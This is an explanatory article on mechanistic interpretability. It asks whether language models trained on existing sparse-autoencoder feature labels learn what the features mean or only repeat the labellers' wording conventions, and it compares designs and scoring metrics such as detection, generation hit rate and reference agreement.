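# Explainer models trained on existing feature labels: do they read features or repeat conventions?

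## What are features, labels and explainer models?

An explainer model is a language model that writes short descriptions of what the internal units of a neural network respond to, such as "city names" or "verbs of returning". This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have used general-purpose language models to write such descriptions for millions of units. Some now train a model on these units and their descriptions so that it can describe units that have none. A model trained this way could learn what the units mean, how descriptions are usually worded, or both.

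### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. The obvious place to start interpreting these numbers is a single neuron, which contributes one number to such a list. Researchers can run a lot of text through the network under study, called the subject model, find the places where the neuron's value is high, and look for what those places have in common.

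This works well for some neurons but not for many others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A short description of one will either omit most of its behaviour or be so vague that it covers nearly anything.

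The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. A network may represent more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works because most properties are absent from most inputs, so the combinations rarely interfere with each other. How far large models rely on superposition is still a matter of hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons don't prove that they do, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. In the example, a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network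 always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs, even though the network has no superposition.

Individual neurons are often hard to describe well, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a unit or direction inside the network whose activity they take to represent some property of the input. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons.

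The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that takes in the subject model's activations and learns to reproduce them, by way of a middle layer that is usually much wider than its input and almost entirely silent at any moment. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, it approximates an activation vector **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

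where **b** is a constant offset, fᵢ(**x**) is how active feature i is on this input, and **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activities fᵢ and sets negative values to zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions in those amounts. Training penalises the reconstruction error and also the total activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Each **d**ᵢ is one column of the decoder's weight matrix, hence the name decoder direction.

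In "Towards Monosemanticity", the relevant layer of the subject model had 512 neurons. The SAE examined most closely split these into 4,096 features, and the largest split them into 131,072. The paper leaves open whether the model is really made of such features or whether the decomposition is a convenient description after the fact. A decoder direction is a list of numbers (4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) with no words attached, so labelling it requires finding out what it stands for.

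### From a feature to a label

Researchers were already generating text descriptions of neurons in image models by 2022. For language models, the starting point is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), whose method Feldhus and Kopf (2025) call seminal in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. The method has three roles, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out in *Automated Interpretability*. The subject model, whose neurons were explained, was GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small system. The explainer, GPT-4, received passages on which a neuron was highly active, with the activation of each token, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 was also the simulator, which predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. The explanation was scored by how well the predicted activations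 matched the true ones.

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000, about a third of one per cent, scored 0.8 or higher. The company wrote that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans. The low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. Atkinson and Feucht report that in one layer the average neuron scored 0.147, while directions that the researchers had adjusted to be easier to explain averaged 0.718. The comparison is biased in favour of the directions, since the adjustment optimised the same score, but it did suggest that better units than neurons were available.

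Researchers soon applied much the same procedure to SAE features instead of neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version of it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and one of their features shows how it works.

The first step is to run 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model and its SAE and record where each feature is active. This yields exemplars, which are the passages where a feature is most active or a sample from across its range. For one feature, they include someone who wants to "circle back", people "forced to retreat", a sentence about the term "regression", and several things that "will return". A language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then receives forty exemplars of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and an instruction to describe the common pattern concisely.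 The label it produces is "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", with a note that these often indicate a return or reversal. Finally, a judge model receives the label and new passages, some of which activate the feature and some of which, such as those about frozen pizzas and a baritone, do not, and has to sort them into these two groups.

The label is already a little broader than its exemplars, which all concern going back. Paulo and colleagues found that exemplars from the top of the activation range lead to narrow labels, while exemplars spread across the whole range sometimes lead to labels that are too broad. Repeating the procedure across a whole SAE produces a label corpus, a large collection of features paired with labels. The public website Neuronpedia hosts many of these corpora.

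### Four scores

Researchers judge labels with four different scores, and a label can do well on one and badly on another.

Bills and colleagues introduced the *simulation score*. A simulator uses the label to predict the feature's activation at every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Labels score higher when they locate the exact token, but scoring takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, also argued in July 2024 that the method scores broad labels too highly. In their example, a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", yet a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

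The *detection score* tests a label on whole passages instead of individual tokens. A judge receives the label and a set of passages, and picks those on which it expects the feature to be active. F1, a common summary of the results, combines precision (the share of picked passages on which the feature is active) with recall (the share of active passages that the judge picked).

For the *generation score*, a language model writes new texts to fit the label, and the subject model processes them. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) reports the score as a hit rate, the share of these texts on which the feature has any nonzero activation. This is lenient because a faint response to one token counts as a hit.

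*Reference agreement* measures how closely a new description matches the feature's existing label, without using activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model as the judge. It rates similarity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and it agreed with human raters about 81% of the time. If the existing label is wrong, a description that repeats the mistake gets a perfect score and a correct one gets a low score.

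Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", which could be described as "city names". Suppose that such a feature is active on the name of any city and on nothing else, but that its existing label is "place names", which is slightly too broad. The detection test has ten active passages and ten inactive ones, two of which mention a river or a country.

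Given the label "place names", the judge picks all ten active passages and the two with the river and the country. Precision is 10/12, recall is 10/10, and F1 is 0.91. But a model that writes ten texts about places will often choose mountains, rivers or countries. If only four of the ten name a city, the hit rate is 40%. The narrower label "capital cities of Asia" has perfect precision, but only three of the active passages mention one, so recall falls to 3/10 and F1 to 0.46. Every text written to this label names a city, so the hit rate is 100%.

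| Label for the invented feature | Detection (F1) | Generation (hit rate) | Reference agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "place names" (on file) | 0.91 | 40% | 1.00 |
| "capital cities of Asia" | 0.46 | 100% | 0.25 |
| "city names" | 1.00 | 100% | 0.75 |

The broad label scores higher on detection, while the narrow one scores higher on generation. Reference agreement ranks the careless label above the correct one only because the careless label was written first and became the reference.

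Real features can behave this way too. Pepper and colleagues searched 1,000 features of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the candidate labels on which the two activation-based scores disagreed most. For one feature, the label "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" had a detection score of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero, while "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had a detection score of zero and a hit rate of 100%. These cases were chosen for being extreme, so they are little evidence of how often such disagreement happens. Pepper and colleagues' explanation is that a typical feature has a core of concepts that activate it reliably and a periphery of concepts that activate it less reliably. On this account, broad labels include the periphery, while narrow ones lead the writing model to write about the core.

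### Why train an explainer on old labels?

The first reason people mention is cost. An SAE can have millions of features, and a subject model can have several SAEs at every layer. The price of a label depends heavily on which model writes it. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features with an open model at about $200. EleutherAI had estimated $1,300 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with an open model and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, with $5 going to writing the labels and $45 to scoring them. Writing alone therefore cost nearly a cent per label, almost fifty times the rate that Paulo and colleagues estimated.

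These prices are from 2024 and 2025, but cost is still a concern. Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, that labels from a frontier model can be expensive and that scoring them costs even more. They propose using a cheaper model that translates a feature's vector directly into text, although the one they tried was trained mostly without labels.

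The cost argument for trained explainers is weaker than it looks, because they don't reduce the cost of scoring, which took nine-tenths of the money in the 540-feature project. The saving is large only if the labels aren't checked.

Labeling also takes time. EleutherAI measured about three seconds per label for a 70-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card, or about 36 days for a million features. Much of the model's input is exemplars, since forty passages of 32 tokens add up to 1,280 tokens before any instructions.

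The better argument, to my mind's eye of a working labeller, is the one about exemplars.

 

Some features rarely or never activate. In one SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% were never active over their 10 million tokens, and that 30% were active no more than 200 times. Some of the inactive features did activate on longer passages, but each new SAE requires another pass over the text, and the usual procedure has no examples to use for a feature that never activates.

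Trained explainers avoid this to different degrees. An exemplar-reading explainer still needs the passages, so its only saving comes from using a smaller or cheaper model. A vector-reading explainer receives only the feature's vector, inserted into its own activity in place of a word, and needs no exemplars after training. Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues both train vector-reading explainers on SAE features and their existing labels. Li and colleagues describe the result as a scalable complement to existing methods, which seems right because the older procedure still has to supply the labels.

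Suppose such an explainer receives the decoder direction of an unlabelled feature and writes "names of places", a fluent phrase that resembles many labels in the corpus. The explainer may have read this from the vector. Or it may write much the same for almost any vector, because labels of that kind are common. It may also have detected that the feature concerns cities, but used the vaguer phrase that a past labeller would have chosen. The output is the same in all three cases, so a fluent, familiar-sounding description does not by itself show that the explainer read the feature.

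## How is an explainer trained on existing labels?

An explainer trained on existing labels receives information about each feature and learns to assign a high probability to that feature's label. Designs differ in whether the explainer receives exemplars or only the feature's vector, how much of the explainer is trained, and who wrote the labels. These differences affect how easily an explainer can lower its loss by learning about the labels instead of the features.

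### Captions for neurons

Researchers trained explainers on labels before they used GPT-4 to label features. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) built MILAN, an exemplar-reading explainer for image models, and trained it on labels written by people. For each of about 20,000 units from seven vision models, they collected the 15 images that activated it most and masked everything except the active regions. For each set, three crowd workers wrote what the regions had in common, which produced 60,000 descriptions.

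Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on these descriptions. An image-captioning network, adapted to take a set of regions instead of a single picture, estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the exemplars E would write the description d. A small language model, trained on the descriptions without images, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit. This is the label prior, the distribution of labels that an explainer would produce if it had no information about the feature. The later designs in this section don't estimate this prior separately.

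The simplest rule would be to output the description with the highest p(d | E). The trouble is that a phrase can be probable for these exemplars just because people write it about everything. MILAN's rule therefore picks the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the exemplars:

MILAN(f) = the d that maximises log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The subtraction lowers the scores of phrases that are common across all units. One unit in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the captioning network gives "grass" a probability of 0.10 for this unit and "grass near animals" 0.06, while across all units the two phrases have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01. The simple rule picks "grass". With the subtraction, "grass" scores ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 and "grass near animals" scores ln(0.06/0.01) = 1.79, so the rule picks the more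 specific phrase.

By Bayes' rule, log p(d | E) − log p(d) equals log p(E | d) − log p(E). The exemplars E are fixed while the description d varies, so the rule selects the description that makes the exemplars most likely, regardless of the label prior p(d).

In practice the full discount produced clumsy text, because it also penalises ordinary words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues weakened it to

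log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

and applied it only to 50 candidates that the captioning network already considered probable. Rearranged with Bayes' rule, the weakened score is log p(E | d) + 0.8 log p(d) plus a constant, so four-fifths of the label prior stays in. In the invented example, "grass" now wins again, by −1.70 to −1.89. A phrase that is five times as common as its rival overall keeps first place as long as the captioning network finds it about 1.4 times as likely for these exemplars. The discount that MILAN actually uses is closer to a tie-breaker than to the formula in its name.

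Even so, the discount made MILAN's descriptions more similar to human ones. Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four image classifiers, each of which they had left out of training, and scored the similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts by a model's representations of their words. With the discount, the scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38, from 0.31 to 0.37, from 0.27 to 0.35 and from 0.30 to 0.31. This is a little surprising, since a generic phrase might seem most likely to match a human description. MILAN still produced some vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns".

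The discount can only remove what annotators write regardless of the unit. If they habitually wrote "dogs" for units that respond to wolves, "dogs" would be probable specifically for wolf exemplars, and subtracting its overall frequency would not correct the mistake. MILAN would repeat the annotators' error even though it had read the exemplars correctly.

### Keeping the best of fifty labels

Once language models could write labels, researchers could generate many for each feature and discard most of them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this at the research organisation Transluce in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rather than SAE features.

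Choi and colleagues began with 2,000 randomly chosen neurons. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model, 10 to 20 exemplars with the active tokens marked, and it wrote 50 candidate labels for each neuron, with separate labels for strong positive and strong negative activity. A simulator then used each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on 25 other passages, 20 from the top of the neuron's range and five chosen at random. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest simulation score.

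Candidate labels for the same neuron can score very differently. One neuron near the end of the model is active on the letters "ab" and similar fragments in several languages. The candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01 for it, while a list of fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The low-scoring label sounds plausible and would suit thousands of other neurons. If GPT-4o-mini had written only one candidate, that label could easily have ended up in the training data.

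Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning label directly from the exemplars, which is called distillation. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidate labels for every neuron in Llama, and the best label for each went into a public database. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the labels of 8,000 neurons from the database. This small explainer scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o-mini explainer that had produced its training labels. The larger gain came from the first round of distillation, after which the best of 50 candidates scored about as well as the best of 150 from the original GPT-4o-mini.

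With selection, the explainer is trained on whichever of GPT-4o-mini's candidate labels best predicts a neuron's activity, instead of on any label GPT-4o-mini generates. The choice depends heavily on the simulator that makes these predictions, which is itself a Llama model fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's labels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may have learned links between labels and activations that make no sense to a person. Selection would then favour labels that only the simulator can use to predict activity.

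The same problem affects the comparison with a human expert. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the one with consistently higher scores, who was also one of the paper's authors, described 100 neurons. The GPT-4o-mini explainer averaged 0.61 on these neurons and the human 0.55, and the explainer scored higher on 75 of them. When a larger Llama model without fine-tuning was the simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, and the explainer scored higher on 65. Its lead therefore doesn't depend entirely on a simulator trained on its own kind of label. But the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron, while the human, who could test descriptions on the simulator and revise them, made about three. That difference alone could explain a gap of this size. The 8-billion-parameter explainer wasn't compared with the human, so the evidence that it matches an expert is indirect.

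### Asking an untrained model about a vector

Vector-reading explainers developed from a technique that needs no training. It takes a vector from inside a model, puts it in place of a word in a new prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt might ask for the meaning of "X" and begin the answer with 'The meaning of "X" is', with the vector in place of X. Pepper and colleagues recount that Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced the technique in 2024 as SelfIE (self-interpretation of embeddings), and that in the same year Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed Patchscopes, a framework that treats SelfIE and several older methods as versions of the same operation.

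This can work because every word enters a language model as a vector. The model processes the inserted vector like any other, and if it resembles the model's own representation of cities, the continuation may be about cities. But a decoder direction comes from the middle of the network and is inserted where a word vector normally goes, so a good match is partly luck.

A direction has no natural length, so the experimenter has to choose a multiplier for the vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues found in 2024 that the best multiplier differs from one vector to the next and that most vectors work only within a narrow range. Outside this range the model still writes fluently. In an example from Pepper and colleagues, a feature responds to code that handles events, such as clicks in a program. At a multiplier of 1 the untrained model described "a small hill or mound of earth", at 2 a device that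 reports an event, and at 3 a formal meeting or announcement. Texts written to fit these descriptions activated the feature 0%, 17% and 3% of the time.

### Training the model that receives the vector

Li and colleagues keep the insertion and train the model that receives it. The prompt asks, in one of several wordings, what a feature at a given layer means, and the vector occupies the position of a single token between two markers. The existing label is the answer that the explainer has to learn. The loss is

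L = − average of log p(label | Π**v**, ℓ)

where **v** is the feature's vector, ℓ is its layer, and the average runs over the training features. Π is a learned matrix that converts the vector to the right size when the explainer and the subject model have activations of different lengths. An explainer that starts as a copy of the subject model doesn't need one.

The explainer is trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is computed token by token. Suppose the existing label is "city names", and the explainer, given the feature's vector, assigns a probability of 0.2 to "city" as the first word and then 0.9 to "names". The loss for this label is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.9, or about 1.7. Training raises both probabilities. If the explainer had put most of its probability on "urban", which could begin an equally good description, the loss would penalize it, because the loss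 depends on the label's tokens and not on the feature's activations.

Li and colleagues use SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B. They formally define the target label as the one that best predicts a feature's activations, but for SAE features they take the labels from Neuronpedia. They hold out 50 features per layer, 1,550 in total, for testing. They report 131,000 SAE features per layer in the main text but 32,000 in an appendix. The larger figure fits their learning curve, where 1,024 features per layer make up 0.8% of the training set.

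Researchers train either all of the explainer's weights or, using LoRA, a much smaller set of added ones. The layer number in the prompt matters little. In a test on 100 features, about 77% of the output tokens stayed the same when the researchers removed it, and 75% when they replaced it with a wrong one. In effect, the vector is the only input that distinguishes one feature from another.

The explainer may start as a copy of the subject model, but fine-tuning turns it into a different model. Li and colleagues accept this, keep the subject model fixed, and say that their explainers explain "themselves" only in a loose sense.

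### Training only an adapter

Pepper and colleagues avoid the change by freezing the language model completely. They train a small function, which they call an adapter, that transforms the vector before it enters the prompt. The simplest useful version is

f(**h**) = α**h** + **b**

where **h** is the feature's vector, scaled to length 1, α is a single number and **b** is a vector. Since **b** has as many entries as **h**, training sets just 4,097 numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The loss is again the cross-entropy on the label's tokens, averaged over those tokens. Each label ends with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn token, from which the adapter learns to make the frozen model stop after one description.

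This function multiplies every feature's vector by the same α and adds the same **b**, so **b**'s contribution to a description can't depend on the feature. Adding **b** accounts for most of the improvement in the loss.

Larger adapters can transform different directions in different ways. The low-rank version is f(**h**) = α**h** + UVᵀ**h** + **b**, where U and V are narrow matrices with r columns each. With r = 64, it has about 528,000 parameters. The full-rank version, f(**h**) = W**h** + **b**, can apply any linear transformation and has 16.8 million parameters.

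On held-out labels for SAE features from Llama, the simple adapter reached a loss of 1.79, the low-rank adapter 1.62 and the full-rank adapter 1.74. The full-rank adapter's loss on its own training labels was much lower, at 0.64. It gave a typical token a probability of about 53% in a label it had trained on and about 18% in a new one. Pepper and colleagues compare it to a lookup table, which seems fair, because a vector-reading explainer with enough parameters can memorise which label belongs to which vector and so reach a very low loss on its training labels.

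Their training data included SAE features and labels from Neuronpedia and from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Another set paired vectors with descriptions of Wikipedia topics. The researchers made these vectors by asking a model to talk about each of 49,637 topics, recording its activations and subtracting the average. The language model Claude wrote about 17 descriptions per topic. Because each topic was known in advance, these labels do not rely on guesses from exemplars. The full-rank adapter worked best on this set, probably because the vectors vary mostly within about 200 dimensions, which limits how much the adapter can memorise.

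Freezing the model lowers the hit rate only slightly. On the Goodfire features, the simple adapter, which leaves the model frozen, had a hit rate of 59.2%, against 62.3% for an explainer that Pepper and colleagues trained with LoRA on the same data.

Both figures depend on a selection step, because the vector's length still matters after training. Pepper and colleagues generate six descriptions per feature, scaling the vector by different multipliers, and keep the one that scores best. They then score it again on new texts so that a lucky first score doesn't inflate the average. The comparison methods also get six candidates, so the procedure is fair, but the scores measure the explainer and the selection step together, and selection requires running the subject model and its SAE. Someone who uses the adapter to save compute and takes its first description should expect a lower score.

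### Adding the vector halfway up

A decoder direction from layer 16 has its meaning in the activations of layer 16, which suggests inserting it there instead of at the bottom of the model. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do this. Their explainer receives a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:", and they add the direction to the activations of the last four tokens:

**h**′ = **h** + α n̄ **v̂**

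Here **h** is the activation already at that position, **v̂** is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and n̄ is the average length of the activations at the four positions. With α at its default of 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation, so most of the original activation remains. In the designs of Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues, the vector replaces a token instead.

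Training updates only the layers after the insertion point, the final normalisation and the output layer. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the activations at the insertion point are still the ones the SAE decomposed. The loss is the cross-entropy on the label's tokens, as before. The explainer writes descriptions of at most 15 tokens, and often much shorter ones, such as "forever", "gu- prefix" and "lively atmosphere".

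The labels come from Neuronpedia. Meng and colleagues found many of them unreliable, so they filter them using another language model, Qwen3-30B, which compares each label with the feature's exemplars in two rounds. A label qualifies only if the exemplars share a consistent pattern (at least 4 on a 5-point scale), the label is specific (also at least 4), and it fits at least seven of eight exemplars.

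Choi and colleagues choose among candidate labels for the same neuron, whereas Meng and colleagues choose among features and drop those whose labels fail. Features without a clear pattern are therefore missing from both the training data and the test sets. Meng and colleagues' results apply to features that already have a good label, for which an explainer is least needed.

Researchers can also apply a trained explainer to a different subject model. A matrix converts directions from two smaller Gemma models into the activation space of the 27-billion-parameter model that the explainer is based on. The matrix is trained on ordinary text without labels.

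### How many labels does it take?

Meng and colleagues trained their 27-billion-parameter explainer on training sets of increasing size and measured reference agreement, the share of descriptions that a judge accepts as matching the existing label. The general test set contains 1,000 features from across the SAE. The low-index test set contains 200 features from the beginning of the SAE's list, where this kind of SAE tends to put the features that matter most for reconstruction.

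| Training pairs | General test set | Low-index test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% |
| 3,000 | 38.4% | 76.0% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% | 76.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% |
| 24,000 | 51.0% | 78.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% |

The first 1,500 pairs produce about two-thirds of the total gain on the general set, and each doubling after that adds roughly three percentage points. The stricter filter on the low-index features doesn't explain their higher scores, since features from the whole SAE that passed the same filter reached only 56.1% with 48,000 pairs.

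Lenient grading raises the absolute scores. The judge is the same Qwen model that filtered the labels, and it accepts a description that is broader or narrower than the label or strongly associated with it, so "place names" would count as a full match for "city names". Meng and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. With 1,000 test features, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the last increase, from 51.0% to 52.3%, could be noise.

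The jump from 1.6% to 36.4% is hard to interpret because the model learns several things at once. Before training, it has never had to complete a sentence about a vector added to its activations. From the first 1,500 pairs, it learns to answer with a short phrase and what such phrases usually look like, and it gets practice in using the direction. The prompt may also partly explain the very low starting point. Li and colleagues asked an untrained Llama model for the meaning of a word and took the best of five answers, and the average similarity to the existing labels was 0.40. Their judge gives partial credit, so the two numbers aren't comparable, but 1.6% is not a general measure of what untrained models can do.

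Another experiment suggests that the explainers do learn to use the vector. Meng and colleagues retrained their explainer with different values of α, the strength of the added vector. Agreement on the general set stayed between 50.6% and 53.6% for values from 0.1 to 1, but fell to 18.9% at 0.01. The labels were the same throughout, so well over half of the agreement at normal strength depends on the vector being strong enough to use. The remaining agreement could come from the explainer still making some use of the vector, or from phrases that match many labels.

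Li and colleagues trained a Llama explainer and a Qwen explainer on labels for the same Llama features. With 1,024 labels per layer, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final score, while the Qwen explainer reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower. Both had seen the same phrases equally often. If early progress came only from learning how labels are worded, the two should have improved at about the same rate.

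The table lists the designs by what the explainer receives, what training changes and where the labels come from.

| Design | Input for each feature | Trained parameters | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues | 15 images, active regions visible | Captioning network and a small language model | Crowd workers, three per unit |
| Choi and colleagues | 10–20 passages, active tokens marked | GPT-4o-mini, then an 8-billion-parameter Llama | GPT-4o-mini, best of 50 and then best of 25 by simulation score |
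| SelfIE | Vector in place of a word | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Vector in place of a token, plus the layer number | All weights, or a small added set (LoRA) | Neuronpedia |
| Pepper and colleagues | Vector in place of a token, after the adapter | Adapter only, 4,097 to 16.8 million parameters | Neuronpedia and Goodfire; Claude for Wikipedia topics |
| Meng and colleagues | Vector added to four tokens at one layer | Layers after the insertion, final normalisation, output layer | Neuronpedia, filtered by Qwen3-30B |

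## What conventions do the existing labels carry?

An explainer's loss counts every word of a label as part of the correct answer. But much of a label comes from the way someone produced it, including its length, its opening words, how fine a distinction it draws and the mistakes its author tends to make. These regularities are label conventions, and a model trained on the labels can learn them along with what the features mean.

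### Who wrote the labels?

People wrote the MILAN annotations, the oldest corpus. Each unit has three descriptions, which at least shows that several phrases can fit the same unit.

Language models wrote Neuronpedia's labels. Some of the labels for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, come from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method, which was the site's primary method before it introduced a more concise one. The *oai_token-act-pair* method uses the default prompts of Bills and colleagues, with changes for newer models. EleutherAI notes that these prompts put each token on its own line, together with its activation.

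One label that GPT-4o-mini wrote this way is "file formats and their associated functions". For that feature, Neuronpedia lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in total, from a version of the Pile, a large public text collection. The choice of text may affect the labels. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) took a proportional sample of the same collection, in which 36% of the text was scientific papers and abstracts and another 14% was court opinions and patents. A feature that responds to plural nouns everywhere will often activate on scientific prose in this collection, and a labeller could mistake it for a scientific feature.

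Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia's labels for Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model wrote these labels from exemplars too. The test set covers 31 of Llama's 32 layers because Neuronpedia had no features for layer 3.

Pepper and colleagues also trained on labels from Goodfire. Tracing the conventions in those labels would require knowing which model and prompt produced them. According to Neuronpedia's *fall update*, the site now offers its own automatic labelling for Goodfire's SAE of Llama 3.3 70B, so a feature in that SAE can have two labels from different sources.

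### From prompt to label to explainer

Neuronpedia has revised its prompts several times, and the revisions give some idea of what the older labels were like. A May 2025 version, documented in Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, instructs the labelling model to be more concise and to leave out wording such as "phrases related to...", probably because earlier labels often contained it. Another method, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, uses fewer instructions and examples and relies more on the model's ability.

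Neuronpedia shows both styles for one Gemma Scope feature. With the old prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrote "sections labeled as 'Explanation' or related terms indicating clarifications or analyses". With the newer one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "explanation and document structure". An explainer trained on the first style would learn to write very different labels from one trained on the second, even if both read the feature equally well.

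Trained explainers seem to pick up the older style. Li and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "rather than..." and "not...". Its Neuronpedia label, "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", is wrong. Their explainer correctly described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The explainer got this meaning from the vector, since the label would not have helped, but its wording follows the label corpus.

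Meng and colleagues trained their explainer on labels for a newer set of SAEs, and its descriptions are worded differently. In one table of examples, five of its six descriptions of single features join two nouns with "and", such as "exhaustion and fatigue" and "coffee and its contexts". The examples were selected, so the count is only suggestive.

How a phrase first gets into model-written labels is less clear. It may come from the example labels in the prompt or from the labelling model's own tendencies. The examples have some effect. When Puri and colleagues increased the number of examples from none to twenty, the labels scored higher on three of four measures.

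Their published prompt also includes an example that conflicts with its instructions. The instructions are to describe the highlighted tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary. In the first example, the highlighted tokens are "United States", "threats" and "U.S.", and the model answer is "U.S. deterrence policies and moral stance on global threats". The word "deterrence" appears in one of the sentences but isn't highlighted, and neither sentence mentions morality. A labelling model that imitates this answer will write broader labels than the instructions call for. Neuronpedia's prompts are different, but they also combine instructions with worked examples.

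These conventions can also affect the scoring. Li and colleagues trained their simulator on Neuronpedia's labels, so it may work better with a description in the usual wording than with an equally accurate one in unfamiliar wording.

### One label for many features

Several features can share a label that is true of each of them. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often this happens among 722 SAE features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand in two small language models. The features have 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features at 18 places in the two models.

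McCann measures in bits how well the labels identify features. With N features, of which nₐ have the label a, the labels supply on average

log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

bits. Suppose there are eight features, four of them labelled "plural nouns" and four with labels of their own. Picking out one feature takes 3 bits. The shared label leaves 4/8 × log₂ 4 = 1 bit unresolved, so the labels supply 2. For the 722 real features, identification takes 9.50 bits and the labels supply 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely features would. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the shortfall.

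These numbers don't transfer to Neuronpedia's labels. The fifteen most common labels in McCann's data cover 326 features, and all fifteen concern grammatical number or gender. Labels will repeat in a corpus that concentrates on such a small area of grammar. Some repetition is also correct, since a model can represent plural nouns at several layers. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often but did not measure them. Exact repeats could well be rarer among Neuronpedia's older labels, which are often long, even if many mean much the same thing.

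The annotators' notes are better evidence of a convention. The annotators noted that some features labelled "plural nouns" are active in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages. For 39 of the 70 features with notes, the notes include hedges such as "mostly" or "except". The annotators saw these differences but left them out of the labels, so an explainer trained on the labels alone learns to leave them out too.

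A detection test doesn't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because it checks each label against one feature at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. A judge receives the label and two passages. The first activates the labelled feature but not a similar neighbour, and the second activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the first passage as the better match. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. The paper does not run this test.

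### Labels that are too broad

A label that many features share is often too broad for each of them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) write that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They look for sentences that closely resemble a feature's exemplars but don't activate the feature. If a feature responds only to cities, such sentences can show that the label "place names" is wrong, which randomly chosen passages rarely will.

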